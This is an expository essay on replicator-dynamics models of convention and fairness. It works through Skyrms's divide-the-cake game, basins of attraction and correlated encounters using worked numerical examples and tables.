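# Replicator-dynamics models of fairness, convention and the social contract

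## What does it mean to say that a norm evolves?

Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed, is the mathematical study of how ways of behaving spread or die out in a population whose members keep interacting. In 1930 R. A. Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. Members of the scarcer sex have more offspring on average, so parents that tend to produce that sex have more grandchildren, until the numbers even out. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to explain why animals so often settle contests without a fight to the death. Economists and philosophers later applied the same mathematics to human customs, such as the rules by which people share goods, trust strangers and use words.

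In the cultural version of these models, a norm evolves when the people who follow it do better than average and others adopt it. Nobody has to propose the norm or consent to it. In *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes the social contract as a collection of norms that arose without a single founding pact. By a norm he means a convention that people enforce with legal penalties or social pressure.

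### Too many reasonable answers

In this literature, a game is any situation in which what each person gets also depends on what the others do. A strategy is a way of playing the game, and a payoff is a number for how well a player does under a given combination of strategies. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms began with a very small game. Two people must divide a cake, and neither has a better claim to it than the other. Each writes down a final demand and hands it to a referee. If the demands total more than 100%, neither gets any cake; otherwise, each gets what they asked for. Economists call this the demand game, or divide-the-dollar when the players divide money. Almost everyone asks for half. When Nydegger and Owen had people divide a real dollar, all of them split it evenly.

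It is hard to explain why two rational players, each wanting as much as they can get, would split evenly. The standard tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The even split is one, because a player who asks for more than half gets nothing and a player who asks for less gets less. But a split of two thirds to one third is also an equilibrium, as is every other pair of positive demands that adds up to 100%. All of these equilibria are strict, which means that a player who moves away from them alone does worse, so strictness cannot separate the even split from the rest.

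Making the players impartial does not help much either. John Harsanyi proposed that they choose a division before a fair coin decides who gets which piece. If one piece is a share $p$ and the other $1-p$, each player expects $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ whatever $p$ is, so a player who cares only about the expected amount of cake has no reason to prefer an even split to a 99–1 split. John Rawls had the players judge each division by its worst outcome for them, which does yield equal shares. Skyrms asks why both players should be so pessimistic, since they cannot both be unlucky.

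In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that two men rowing a boat keep stroke with each other without having made any promises. He thought that property, money and language came about in the same way, by a convention that "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression". David Lewis gave a precise definition of convention in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he defined it as a regularity in a recurring situation to which everyone conforms and expects the others to conform. People have roughly the same preferences about the outcomes, and each prefers that everybody conform once nearly everybody does. Another regularity would have served as well if people had followed it, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Driving on the right is the usual example. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls Lewis's account, with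 the work that followed it, arguably the received view in philosophy.

The definition fits rowers and drivers better than it fits two people dividing a cake, whose interests partly conflict. The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf have loosened it to include customs of property and reciprocity. In the looser sense, a convention is a regularity that each person follows because others do, where another regularity would have served as well.

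Lewis also needed to explain how people settle on one convention out of several. He argued that they converge on the salient option, the one that stands out through precedent or some feature of its own. He took the idea from Thomas Schelling, who had asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York without arranging it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Skyrms objected that this explanation is incomplete, because each person still needs a reason to think that the others will go by what stands out.

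Traditional contract theory asks what terms rational people would accept if they were setting up a society. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, distinguishes this question, which concerns what would justify a contract, from the question of how the social contracts people actually live under came about. Evolutionary theorists, including Skyrms, work on the second question. Among the economists who do so, Ken Binmore argues that life in society has the structure of a bargaining game, Sugden analyses conventions as strategies that can resist newcomers, and H. Peyton Young models people who respond to past play and occasionally choose at random. These models describe how populations change, and whether they bear on what is just is disputed.

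### From one pair of players to a population

A population needs a stronger idea of stability than Nash's. Take a game in which two players of strategy A get 2 each, while every other pairing pays both players 1. If everyone plays B, nobody gains by switching alone, so B is in Nash equilibrium with itself. But a lone A player loses nothing either, and once two A players meet they do better than everyone else, and A spreads. Maynard Smith's evolutionarily stable strategy rules such cases out. It is a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, does better than any rare alternative. Write $\pi(s \mid t)$ for the payoff of playing $s$ against $t$. Then $s$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $t$, one of two things holds:

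- $\pi(s \mid s) > \pi(t \mid s)$, so that the newcomer does worse against the established strategy;
- $\pi(s \mid s) = \pi(t \mid s)$ and $\pi(s \mid t) > \pi(t \mid t)$, so that the newcomer does equally well against the established strategy but worse when newcomers meet each other.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it forms a strict equilibrium when both players use it. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

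The test applies to a population that has already arrived somewhere. For the journey one needs a rule of change, and the oldest and most widely used is the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, let $f_i$ be the average payoff of that strategy against the current mix, and let $\bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$ be the average payoff of the whole population. Then

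$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below. If a fifth of the population uses a strategy that earns 3 while the average is 2, its share is growing at a rate of 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 per unit of time. The payoff difference is multiplied by the strategy's current share, $x_i$, because a strategy must have users before anyone can inherit or copy it.

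There is a version for populations that change in rounds or generations:

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}.$$

Here $x_i'$ is the share in the next round, and payoffs must be non-negative, with a positive average. Subtracting $x_i$ from both sides gives a change of $x_i (f_i - \bar f)/\bar f$ per round, and if each round's change is small, we can treat the process as continuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) also divides by $\bar f$ in its continuous equation. Because $\bar f$ is the same positive number for every strategy at any given moment, leaving it out changes how fast the population moves but not its path.

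Both forms assume that the population is very large, so luck in individual encounters averages out and the shares change predictably. They also assume that people meet at random, so the chance of meeting a user of strategy $j$ is $x_j$, and $f_i = \sum_j x_j\,\pi(i \mid j)$. Neither form introduces new strategies, so a population of only cooperators stays that way forever, even in a game where a single cheat would prosper. If every strategy is present at the outset, however rare, any strategy that does worse than some other one against every possible opponent dwindles towards zero, as Ethan Akin proved in 1980.

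Every stable resting point of the replicator dynamics is a Nash equilibrium, and every evolutionarily stable state is a stable resting point. The population can reach such a point without anyone reasoning about equilibria.

### Why the same equation can describe culture

In biology the payoff is offspring, and children inherit strategies from their parents. Customs do not spread that way, so applying the replicator equation to them needs another justification, and the main one is imitation. In *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, Jonas Björnerstedt and Jörgen Weibull (1996) considered a population large enough to treat as continuous, whose members observe one another at random and imitate those who do better. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* summarises their result that such a population follows the path of the replicator dynamics.

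Suppose each person occasionally compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and, if that person did better, switches to their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Users of $i$ and users of $j$ meet in proportion to $x_i x_j$. Switches in the two directions partly cancel, leaving a net flow from $j$ to $i$ proportional to $x_i x_j (f_i - f_j)$. Summing over all $j$ gives $x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

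Imitation can lead people to worse actions if the chance of switching doesn't depend on the size of the payoff gap. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, looked for the best rule for someone who sees one other person's action and payoff each round, remembers nothing older, and wants a rule that never lowers expected payoffs, whatever the odds attached to each action. The best such rule is to copy only people who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. Always copying whoever did better can lower expected payoffs. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, and a risky one pays 6 eight times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.8. When a safe player and a risky player compare results, the risky one is ahead 80% of the time, so always copying the winner draws people towards the worse action. Under the proportional rule, the risky player's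 lead of 1 in 80% of comparisons counts for 0.8 and the safe player's lead of 5 in the other 20% counts for 1.0, so on average people move towards the safe action. This rule approximates the replicator dynamics in a large population over the short run, when people sample one another at random and payoffs have known limits.

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin derived the replicator equation without any copying, from reinforcement learning, in which a person tends to repeat actions that were rewarded. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a learner picks action $i$, and put payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. After each try, she moves the probability of the action she took towards 1, by a fraction equal to the payoff she got, and scales the other probabilities down so that they all still sum to 1. On average, $p_i$ then changes by $p_i(f_i - \bar f)$, with one person's choice probabilities taking the place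 of population shares. The learning process stays close to the replicator equation when each adjustment is small, and over a limited stretch of time.

These results show that the cultural reading is possible, but not that it is true of any particular custom. Young has doubted that it is true of many, since people act on beliefs and desires rather than simply carrying strategies around. The economist Larry Samuelson replies that imitation and reinforcement may be the right models "if we are interested in people, rather than ideally rational agents". Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, likewise defended the equation as a model of cultural evolution by imitation. Some laboratory evidence supports him, though only for one simple family of games. Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and colleagues found in 2018 that people in small groups, playing games in which they had to give signals a meaning,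 behaved much as the replicator dynamics predicts.

Imitation also has weaknesses. People may copy a strategy that is doing well only because of who happens to be around at the moment, and they cannot copy one that nobody is using. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos's *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* compares discrete-time models of biological selection and proportional imitation with a standard learning algorithm. All three become the replicator dynamics when the time steps are very small, but with steps of ordinary size they can behave drastically differently, even in games with two players and two strategies.

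### Left or right

Driving is a convenient example because neither side of the road is inherently better. When two drivers meet, each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If a share $x$ of the population keeps left, a left-driver's average payoff is $x$ and a right-driver's is $1-x$.

If 60% of drivers start on the left, left-drivers earn 0.6 on average, right-drivers earn 0.4, and the population's average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. By the discrete rule, the share on the left in the next round is 0.6 × 0.6/0.52, or about 69%. Left-drivers then earn even more, and their share rises to about 84% in the round after that. If only 40% start on the left, the same arithmetic shrinks their share each round.

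| Round | Start at 60% left | Start at 51% left | Start at 40% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 52% | 31% |
| 2 | 84% | 54% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 58% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 65% | 0.2% |

Each round squares the ratio of left-drivers to right-drivers. A ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25, then about 5, then about 26. A population that starts with 51% left-drivers changes slowly at first but passes 99% by the seventh round. Some details of the model affect the pace of change but not its direction. For example, if every driver also gets a payoff of 1 from other parts of life, a population that starts at 60% reaches only 63% after one round, rather than 69%.

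The continuous form is $dx/dt = x(1-x)(2x-1)$, which is zero when nobody, everybody or exactly half of the drivers keep left. The half-and-half state is a Nash equilibrium, because both sides give a payoff of ½ and no driver gains by switching. It is unstable, because one extra driver on the left makes left the better side, and the gap then widens. The other two states are stable. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations that lead to it. Here, the basin of all-left is every population with more than 50% on the left, and the basin of all-right is every population with less than 50% on the left.

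The payoffs explain why there is a rule of the road and why it survives the occasional driver who breaks it, but not which rule it is. That depends on where the population started and perhaps, if it was near an even split, on a small accident that tipped it one way. This is called path dependence.

Path dependence remains even when one convention is better than the other. Suppose matching on the left now has a payoff of 2, while matching on the right still has a payoff of 1. Left then does better whenever $2x > 1-x$, that is, whenever more than a third of drivers keep left, so its basin grows from half of the possible starting points to two thirds. But a population that starts with 30% on the left still ends up on the right, where everyone gets 1 instead of 2. No driver can fix this alone, because a law or some other push would have to move more than a third of the population at once. In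 *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) reaches much the same conclusion about society at large, arguing that different contracts have evolved in different circumstances, that the existing ones are not altogether admirable, and that people can try to change them.

Theorists often treat the size of a norm's basin of attraction as the probability that the norm will evolve. They say, for example, that all-left will evolve in two thirds of cases because its basin covers two thirds of the possible starting points. This is right only if every starting point is equally likely, an assumption about history that can't be derived from the game.

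Sugden has a more basic complaint, which applies to nearly every model of learning in games. To copy or continue a pattern, people must already agree on what the pattern is. Imagine a newcomer who has only ever watched traffic going upstream, with the river on its left. Both "keep left" and "keep to the river side" fit everything he has seen. On his way home the river is on his right, so the two rules conflict, and one of them puts him in front of oncoming cars. Listing "left" and "right" as the strategies assumes that everyone already identifies the pattern in the same way. Sugden concludes that modellers must bring back something like Lewis's salience, a shared sense of which patterns are natural to continue. The objection seems sound. It doesn't change the arithmetic above, but it means one can claim to have explained only how a population moves between options that its members already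 distinguish in the same way.

### Reading a triangle of three strategies

With two strategies, one number describes the population, so theorists can draw the dynamics as arrows on a line. With three strategies, the shares still add up to 1, so two numbers are enough, and theorists draw the possible populations as points in a triangle. At each corner, everyone uses the same strategy. Along each side, the strategy at the opposite corner is absent. The farther a point is from a side, the larger the share of the strategy at the opposite corner, and at the centre each strategy has a third.

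Hume's case of money is an example. Traders accept gold, silver or shells, and both parties to a trade get 1 if they accept the same thing and 0 if they do not. A population of 50% gold, 30% silver and 20% shells is a point inside the triangle, closest to the gold corner. After one round of the discrete rule it is at about 66%, 24% and 11%, and after two at about 87%, 11% and 2%. A curve through these points ends in the gold corner. A diagram of this kind shows a sample of such curves, with arrows for their direction and, usually, filled dots for stable resting points and open dots for unstable ones.

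In the money game all three corners are stable. Lines from the centre to the middle of each side divide the triangle into three equal regions, which are the basins of gold, silver and shells. The centre is also a resting point, but any small change moves the population away from it. The middle of the side between gold and silver is a saddle point. A population with exactly as much gold as silver, and fewer shells, moves towards it, but one with even slightly more of either metal ends up at that metal's corner.

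A stable point can lie outside the corners of the triangle. In a three-strategy version of the demand game, one of the two stable points lies on a side, where two strategies coexist, and a saddle lies in the interior, where all three are present. To find how often the population reaches equal division, one measures what share of the triangle's starting points lead to each stable point.

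## Does equal division evolve when strangers divide a dollar?

Most equilibria of the demand game fail when strangers from a large population meet at random. A 60–40 split needs one person to ask for 60% and the other for 40%, and strangers can't tell who should ask for which. Skyrms asks which demands could last if everybody made the same one. If everybody asks for 60%, they all get nothing, and a newcomer who asks for 30% always gets it. If everybody asks for 30%, a newcomer who asks for slightly more does better. Only demands of 50% and 100% pass this test, and 100% passes only barely, because a few newcomers who ask for 45% get it whenever they meet each other, while everyone else gets nothing.

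So if a population settles on a single demand, that demand will be half. But it doesn't have to settle on a single demand. The simplest game that shows this has three strategies. Modest players demand 1/3 of the cake, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3. Each cell of the table gives the payoff of the player on the left.

| | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
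| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Let $m$, $f$ and $g$ be the shares of modest, fair and greedy players. With random pairing, their average payoffs are

$$\pi_{\text{modest}} = \tfrac13, \qquad \pi_{\text{fair}} = \tfrac12(1-g), \qquad \pi_{\text{greedy}} = \tfrac23\,m.$$

Modest players earn the same whoever is around. Fair players do badly where there are many greedy players, and greedy players do badly where there are few modest ones. Comparing the formulas in pairs gives three thresholds:

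- fair players earn more than modest players when less than a third of the population is greedy;
- greedy players earn more than modest players when more than half of the population is modest;
- fair players earn more than greedy players when there are fewer than three modest players for every fair one.

### Five resting points, two of them stable

A population stops changing when every strategy still in use earns the same. This is true at the three corners of the triangle, where only one strategy is left. On the side between modest and greedy, the two earn the same when $\tfrac23 m = \tfrac13$, so the population is half modest and half greedy. The other two sides have no resting point between their corners, because fair players earn more than modest ones when nobody is greedy, and more than greedy ones when nobody is modest. Inside the triangle, all three strategies earn the same, 1/3, only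 when half the population is modest, a third is greedy and a sixth is fair.

In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms calculated the eigenvalues of these points to find out which are stable. Small departures from a resting point usually grow or shrink exponentially, at rates given by the eigenvalues. Each point has two eigenvalues because the triangle has two dimensions. If both are negative, departures die out and the point is stable. If one is positive and one negative, the point is a saddle.

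| Modest | Greedy | Fair | Eigenvalues | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/6 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3, 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2, −1/6 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6, −1/12 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.063, −0.147 | No (saddle) |

Most of these rates are a rare type's payoff minus the population average. In an all-fair population the average is 1/2. A rare modest player earns 1/3, so modest players die out at a rate of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. A rare greedy player earns nothing, so greedy players die out at a rate of −1/2. In the half-and-half population the average is 1/3. A rare fair player earns only 1/4, because half of the people she meets are greedy, so fair players die out at a rate of 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12. The other rate there, −1/6, is how fast the modest and greedy shares return to one half each after a disturbance.

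The saddle takes a little calculus. Linearising the equations for $m$ and $g$ around it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1/9 & 1/24 \\ 4/27 & 1/36 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + \lambda/12 - 1/108 = 0$, so they are about 0.0632 and −0.1465. (Skyrms's table has the positive one right; the 0.0619 in his running text is a misprint.) The saddle pushes populations away only slowly. A small departure in the unstable direction takes about eleven units of time to double, so a population that comes near this point can look settled for quite a while.

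The all-greedy corner has an eigenvalue of zero, so the rates alone don't determine what happens to a few fair players there. They earn almost nothing at first because almost everyone they meet is greedy, but they earn something when they meet each other, so they spread very slowly. Skyrms points out that the zero eigenvalue also makes the model structurally unstable, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the equations could change the overall pattern of the arrows. But he shows that the stability of the all-fair state doesn't depend on such details, because fair division attracts nearby populations under any rule by which the highest-earning strategy always gains ground.

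### Three populations, followed round by round

In a population with a third of each type, modest players earn 1/3, fair players earn ½ × 2/3 = 1/3, and greedy players earn 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The average is 8/27, so under the discrete rule the modest and fair shares both rise to 37.5% and the greedy share falls to 25%. Fair players now earn the most, 0.375, compared with 0.333 for modest players and 0.25 for greedy ones. Once the greedy players are nearly gone, modest players have no advantage left, and fair players replace them too.

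In a population that is 50% modest, 40% greedy and 10% fair, modest and greedy players both earn 1/3, while fair players earn ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. The average is 0.33, so the share of fair players falls to 9.1%. As it shrinks, greedy players have fewer failed encounters with fair ones, so the greedy share slowly rises and fair players earn even less.

| Round | Modest | Greedy | Fair | Modest | Greedy | Fair |
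|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 50.5% | 40.4% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 19.0% | 42.9% | 50.8% | 41.0% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 27.9% | 5.1% | 67.1% | 51.0% | 43.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 50.7% | 47.3% | 2.0% |

The fair share passes 99% in the fifteenth round on the left of the table, and drops below 1% in the thirteenth round on the right.

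A population that is 80% modest, 10% greedy and 10% fair ends up all fair, so 10% can be enough fair players to get started. Greedy players do best at first, because there are so many modest players to exploit, and their share triples to 30% within eight rounds. Fair players also do better than modest ones, and their share doubles to 20% over the same period. The population then passes close to the saddle on the fair side and changes slowly there, so fair players do not become a majority until the nineteenth round. They take over because greedy players never quite reach a third of the population.

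### What the unfair outcome costs

The modest-greedy mixture wastes a third of the cake on average (1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3). A quarter of all meetings are between two greedy players, who waste the whole cake, and another quarter are between two modest players, who leave a third of it unclaimed. Nothing is wasted in the remaining half, when a modest player meets a greedy one. The average payoff is 1/3, compared with 1/2 when everyone is fair.

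The greedy players do no better than the modest ones. They get 2/3 half of the time and nothing the other half, so they also average 1/3. Everyone would do better if everyone were fair, but a single player who became fair would earn only 1/4. Under the discrete rule, about 18% of the population, drawn equally from both groups, would have to become fair at the same time for the rest to follow. Random mistakes could in principle cause such a shift, though it may take a very long time.

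A population in which everyone follows the same strategy can behave just like the half-and-half mixture of modest and greedy players. *Models and Reality* (Barrett, Eells and colleagues, 1999) adds such a strategy, Mix, as a fourth option. Mix demands 1/3 or 2/3 on the toss of a coin. It earns 1/3 against itself, while a fair newcomer earns 1/4 against it. Modest and greedy newcomers also earn 1/3 against Mix, but each does worse against its own kind than Mix does against that kind. Mix is therefore evolutionarily stable, as Fair is. The usual claim that demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this game holds only if each player always makes the same demand. Barrett and colleagues could not say whether Fair or Mix would be more robust in a finite population, where luck plays a part.

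### How large are the basins?

As a quick illustration, Skyrms proves without a computer that every population with more than 70% fair players ends up all fair. In these populations, fair players earn at least 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while modest players earn 1/3 and greedy players earn at most 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. This part of the fair basin is a triangle at the fair corner, and it covers only 9% of the starting points.

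The thresholds above give a better bound. Suppose less than a third of the population is greedy and there are fewer than three modest players for every fair one. Fair players then earn the most, so their share grows. Under the continuous equation, the population can't leave this region, so it moves towards equal division. If the greedy share reached a third, fewer than half of the population would be modest, so greedy players would earn the least and their share would fall again. If the ratio of modest to fair players reached three to one, modest players would earn the least and fair players more than the average, so the ratio would fall again. The region covers 5/9 × 3/4 = 5/12 of the triangle, or about 42%. By the same reasoning, the opposite region, where fair players earn the least, leads to the modest-greedy mixture, and it covers 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9. For the rest, nearly half of the triangle,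 one has to follow the curves numerically.

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, did this for a game with more strategies, in which two people divide ten dimes. They picked 100,000 starting populations at random and ran the discrete replicator dynamics on each until it settled, which took 46 generations on average. In every unfair outcome, some people always ask for a low number of dimes $d$, and the others always ask for $10-d$. Low demanders always get $d$. High demanders get $10-d$ only when they meet a low demander, so both groups average $d$ when the share of low demanders is $d/(10-d)$. The last two columns of the table follow from this formula.

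| Where the population ends | Runs out of 100,000 | Share making the low demand | Average payoff in dimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 5 | 62,209 | – | 5 |
| 4–6 mixture | 27,469 | 67% | 4 |
| 3–7 mixture | 8,801 | 43% | 3 |
| 2–8 mixture | 1,483 | 25% | 2 |
| 1–9 mixture | 38 | 11% | 1 |

(The original prints the fourth row as "2-7", which is a slip because those demands don't add up to ten.) No run ended with some people asking for nothing and the others for everything.

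Fair division evolved in 62% of the runs. Almost three quarters of the other runs ended in the mildest mixture, 4–6, where a fifth of the money is wasted. Across all runs, people averaged about 4.5 dimes per meeting out of a possible 5.

Alexander and Skyrms found much the same result when they divided the dollar more coarsely or finely than into dimes, such as into quarters or pennies. Between 57% and 63% of starting points led to fair division. Mixtures closer to an even split had larger basins, so with a hundred pennies the largest unfair basin belongs to the 49–51 mixture. By the formula above, about 96% of people in that mixture ask for 49 cents and the rest ask for 51, and only 2% of the money is wasted. It seems a stretch to call that population unjust, so counting only exact halves as successes probably understates how often the dynamics produces something close to fairness.

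### "More likely than not"

Alexander and Skyrms conclude that fair division is more likely than not. They base this probability on the size of the basin of attraction, a method that assumes every starting state is equally likely. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) make this assumption explicit in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*. A real community's first mix of demands may have depended on how it shared food or what its neighbours did, and a different distribution of starting states would give a different percentage.

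If all starting mixes of demands are assumed to be equally likely, almost no population starts with a prevailing custom. With ten dimes there are eleven possible demands, from nothing to everything. The chance that one particular demand starts out with more than half of the population is $(1/2)^{10}$, so the chance that any demand does is 11/1024, about 1%. This might be a reasonable model of people who have never divided anything before, but it is a poor one of people who bring an existing habit, fair or unfair, to a new situation.

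The philosopher of science Carl Hempel allowed that, other things being equal, we can explain an outcome by showing that its probability is above one half. D'Arms and colleagues conclude that the random-pairing model just about explains fair division by that standard. But they doubt that the standard is high enough, and they call the explanation "statistical at best". Ideally they would like a proof that fair division takes over with probability 1.

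The model's assumption of an infinite population matters less. D'Arms and colleagues built a version with a finite population, in which individuals pair off one by one and chance affects the outcome, and it closely reproduced Skyrms's two basins. Schamehorn (2006), in *The Viability of Skyrms' Divide the Cake Model*, ran a similar simulation many times from each starting point. Chance turned the border between the basins into a band where the same starting population sometimes ended up fair and sometimes did not, but the basins remained on either side.

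Skyrms claims little for this version of the game. He distinguishes explaining how something could have come about, which requires only a stable outcome, from nearly explaining why it had to, which requires an outcome reached from every starting point. With random pairing, fair division is stable, but a large minority of starting points lead to other outcomes. He calls the model's power to explain egalitarian norms at this stage "not impressive", and writes of his account of bargaining as a whole that "the claim of explanatory significance is meant to be modest."

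Changes to the model can make equal division more or less likely to evolve. Zollman (2008), in *Explaining fairness in complex environments*, combined the demand game with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Fair behaviour was more likely to evolve in the combined game than in either game alone, so the 57–63% figure may be too low for people who use one habit in several kinds of bargaining. Equal division is less likely in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, which gives the three dispositions a simple genetic basis with sexual inheritance and gets very different results. This objection has force if the model describes biological evolution, but much less if it describes people imitating one another. Bruner, in *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, notes that evolutionary work on fairness usually assumes a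 windfall and two people in the same position. In the more complicated settings that he studies, evolution tends towards the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. This is an even split when the parties' positions are the same, but it need not be otherwise.

Skyrms changed a different assumption, that people meet at random, because fair players gain a great deal if they meet one another more often than they would by chance.

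## Does meeting one's own kind secure fairness?

In Skyrms's model with correlated encounters, a single number $e$, between 0 and 1, sets how much more often than by chance a strategy meets its own kind. If a share $x_i$ of the population uses strategy $i$, a user of that strategy meets another user of it with probability

$$p(i \mid i) = x_i + e\,(1 - x_i),$$

and meets a user of any other strategy $j$ with probability $(1-e)\,x_j$. It is as if each player met their own kind for certain a fraction $e$ of the time and a random member of the population the rest of the time. With $e = 0$ the pairing is random, and with $e = 1$ people only ever meet their own kind. If 10% of the population is fair and $e = 1/5$, a fair player meets another fair player 28% of the time.

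The average payoffs in the three-strategy demand game become

$$\pi_{\text{modest}} = \tfrac13, \qquad \pi_{\text{fair}} = \tfrac12\big[1-(1-e)\,g\big], \qquad \pi_{\text{greedy}} = \tfrac23(1-e)\,m.$$

Modest players are unaffected. Fair players gain, because they meet greedy players less often. Greedy players lose, because they meet modest players less often and get nothing from each other.

### The threshold of one sixth

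For the modest-greedy mixture to persist, greedy players must still meet modest ones half of the time. Correlation makes greedy players meet one another more often, so the share of modest players must rise to $\frac{1}{2(1-e)}$, which is 5/8 when $e = 1/5$.

Suppose a few fair players turn up in this mixture. Each meets another fair player with probability $e$ and otherwise meets a random member of the mixture, and gets 1/2 from fair and modest partners alike. Their average payoff is therefore

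$$\tfrac12\left[e + (1-e)\cdot\frac{1}{2(1-e)}\right] = \frac{e}{2} + \frac14 .$$

Everyone else earns 1/3, so fair players spread if $e$ is greater than 1/6. At $e = 1/5$ they earn 0.35, an advantage of 1/60, which matches one of the two eigenvalues Skyrms calculated for the mixture at that level of correlation. The other eigenvalue is −1/8, so without fair players the modest and greedy shares still return to 5/8 and 3/8 after a disturbance. Because one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, the mixture is now a saddle rather than a stable point.

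The saddle that random pairing produces inside the triangle also disappears as the correlation $e$ rises. It lies at $m = \frac{1}{2(1-e)}$ and $g = \frac{1}{3(1-e)}$, so its fair share falls from 1/6 without correlation to about 7% at $e = 0.1$ and zero at $e = 1/6$. At that point the saddle meets the mixture, which loses its stability.

Above the threshold, every population that contains some fair players ends up all fair. Whatever the mix, fair players earn more than a weighted average of the other two payoffs, counting modest players for a quarter and greedy players for three quarters. The lead is at least $e/2 - 1/12$, which is again 1/60 at $e = 1/5$. Under the replicator equation, a lead that never closes drives at least one of the two rivals towards extinction, and fair players beat either of them alone. (Skyrms's own argument is that fair players always earn more than the population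 average. This fails in a sliver of cases. With 45% modest players, 55% greedy ones and a trace of fair ones, the fair players earn 0.280 and the average is 0.282. His conclusion holds anyway.)

The population of 50% modest, 40% greedy and 10% fair players lost its fair players under random pairing. With $e = 1/5$ and the same discrete rule, their share instead rises to 11% after one round, 19% after five and 50% after ten. If fair players start out rare in a settled mixture, their share grows by only 5% per round and takes about fourteen rounds to double.

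### Why would greedy players seek each other out?

The formula applies the same $e$ to all three strategies. D'Arms and colleagues ask what could justify this if people have some choice about whom they deal with. Fair players benefit from meeting one another. Modest players get 1/3 from anybody, so they have no reason to prefer one partner to another. Greedy players have good reason to avoid one another, because they get nothing when they meet.

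To test this, D'Arms and colleagues let each player's chance of meeting a given kind of partner in their finite population depend on the player's own strategy. Players who got no cake died off, and the others reproduced in proportion to what they got. When all three strategies had a correlation of 0.2, nearly every population became fair, as in Skyrms's model. When only the fair players had this correlation, the modest-greedy mixture was stable again. D'Arms and colleagues then gave greedy players a correlation of −0.2, which cut their chance of meeting each other by a fifth. They roughly estimated that this made the mixture's basin of attraction 67% larger than when only the fair players were correlated.

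The replicator payoffs show why. The table gives the earnings of a few fair players who enter the mixture. They can invade it only if they earn more than 1/3.

| Who sorts | Modest share of the mixture | A rare fair player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0.25 |
| Everybody, at 0.2 | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| Only fair players, at 0.2 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Fair players at 0.2, greedy players at −0.2 | 37.5% | 0.25 |

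When everybody sorts with a correlation of 0.2, fair players gain 0.10 in payoff. Half of that comes from meeting each other, and half from the larger share of modest players in the mixture, which results from greedy players meeting each other more often. If greedy players instead meet each other only as often as chance would have it, the second half disappears, and fair players need a correlation of more than 1/3 to invade, twice the original threshold. If greedy players avoid each other, the mixture can hold more of them and fewer modest players, and the fair players' correlation of 0.2 gains them nothing.

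The gap between the two thresholds is wider in games with finer demands. In a mixture where some people demand a share $d$ of the cake and the others $1-d$, the same calculation shows that fair newcomers succeed if $e > 2d - \frac{d}{1-d}$ when everybody sorts, and if $e > d$ when only fair players sort.

| Mixture | Threshold if everybody sorts | Threshold if only fair players sort |
|---|---|---|
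| 10–90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 20–80 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 30–70 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 40–60 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 49–51 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.2 for all players destabilises every mixture of this kind. If only fair players have it, it destabilises only the harshest mixtures. The mild ones remain stable, including the 40–60 mixture, which was by far the most common unfair outcome in Alexander and Skyrms's ten-dime game. The objection is therefore stronger in that game than in the three-strategy game for which D'Arms and colleagues raised it.

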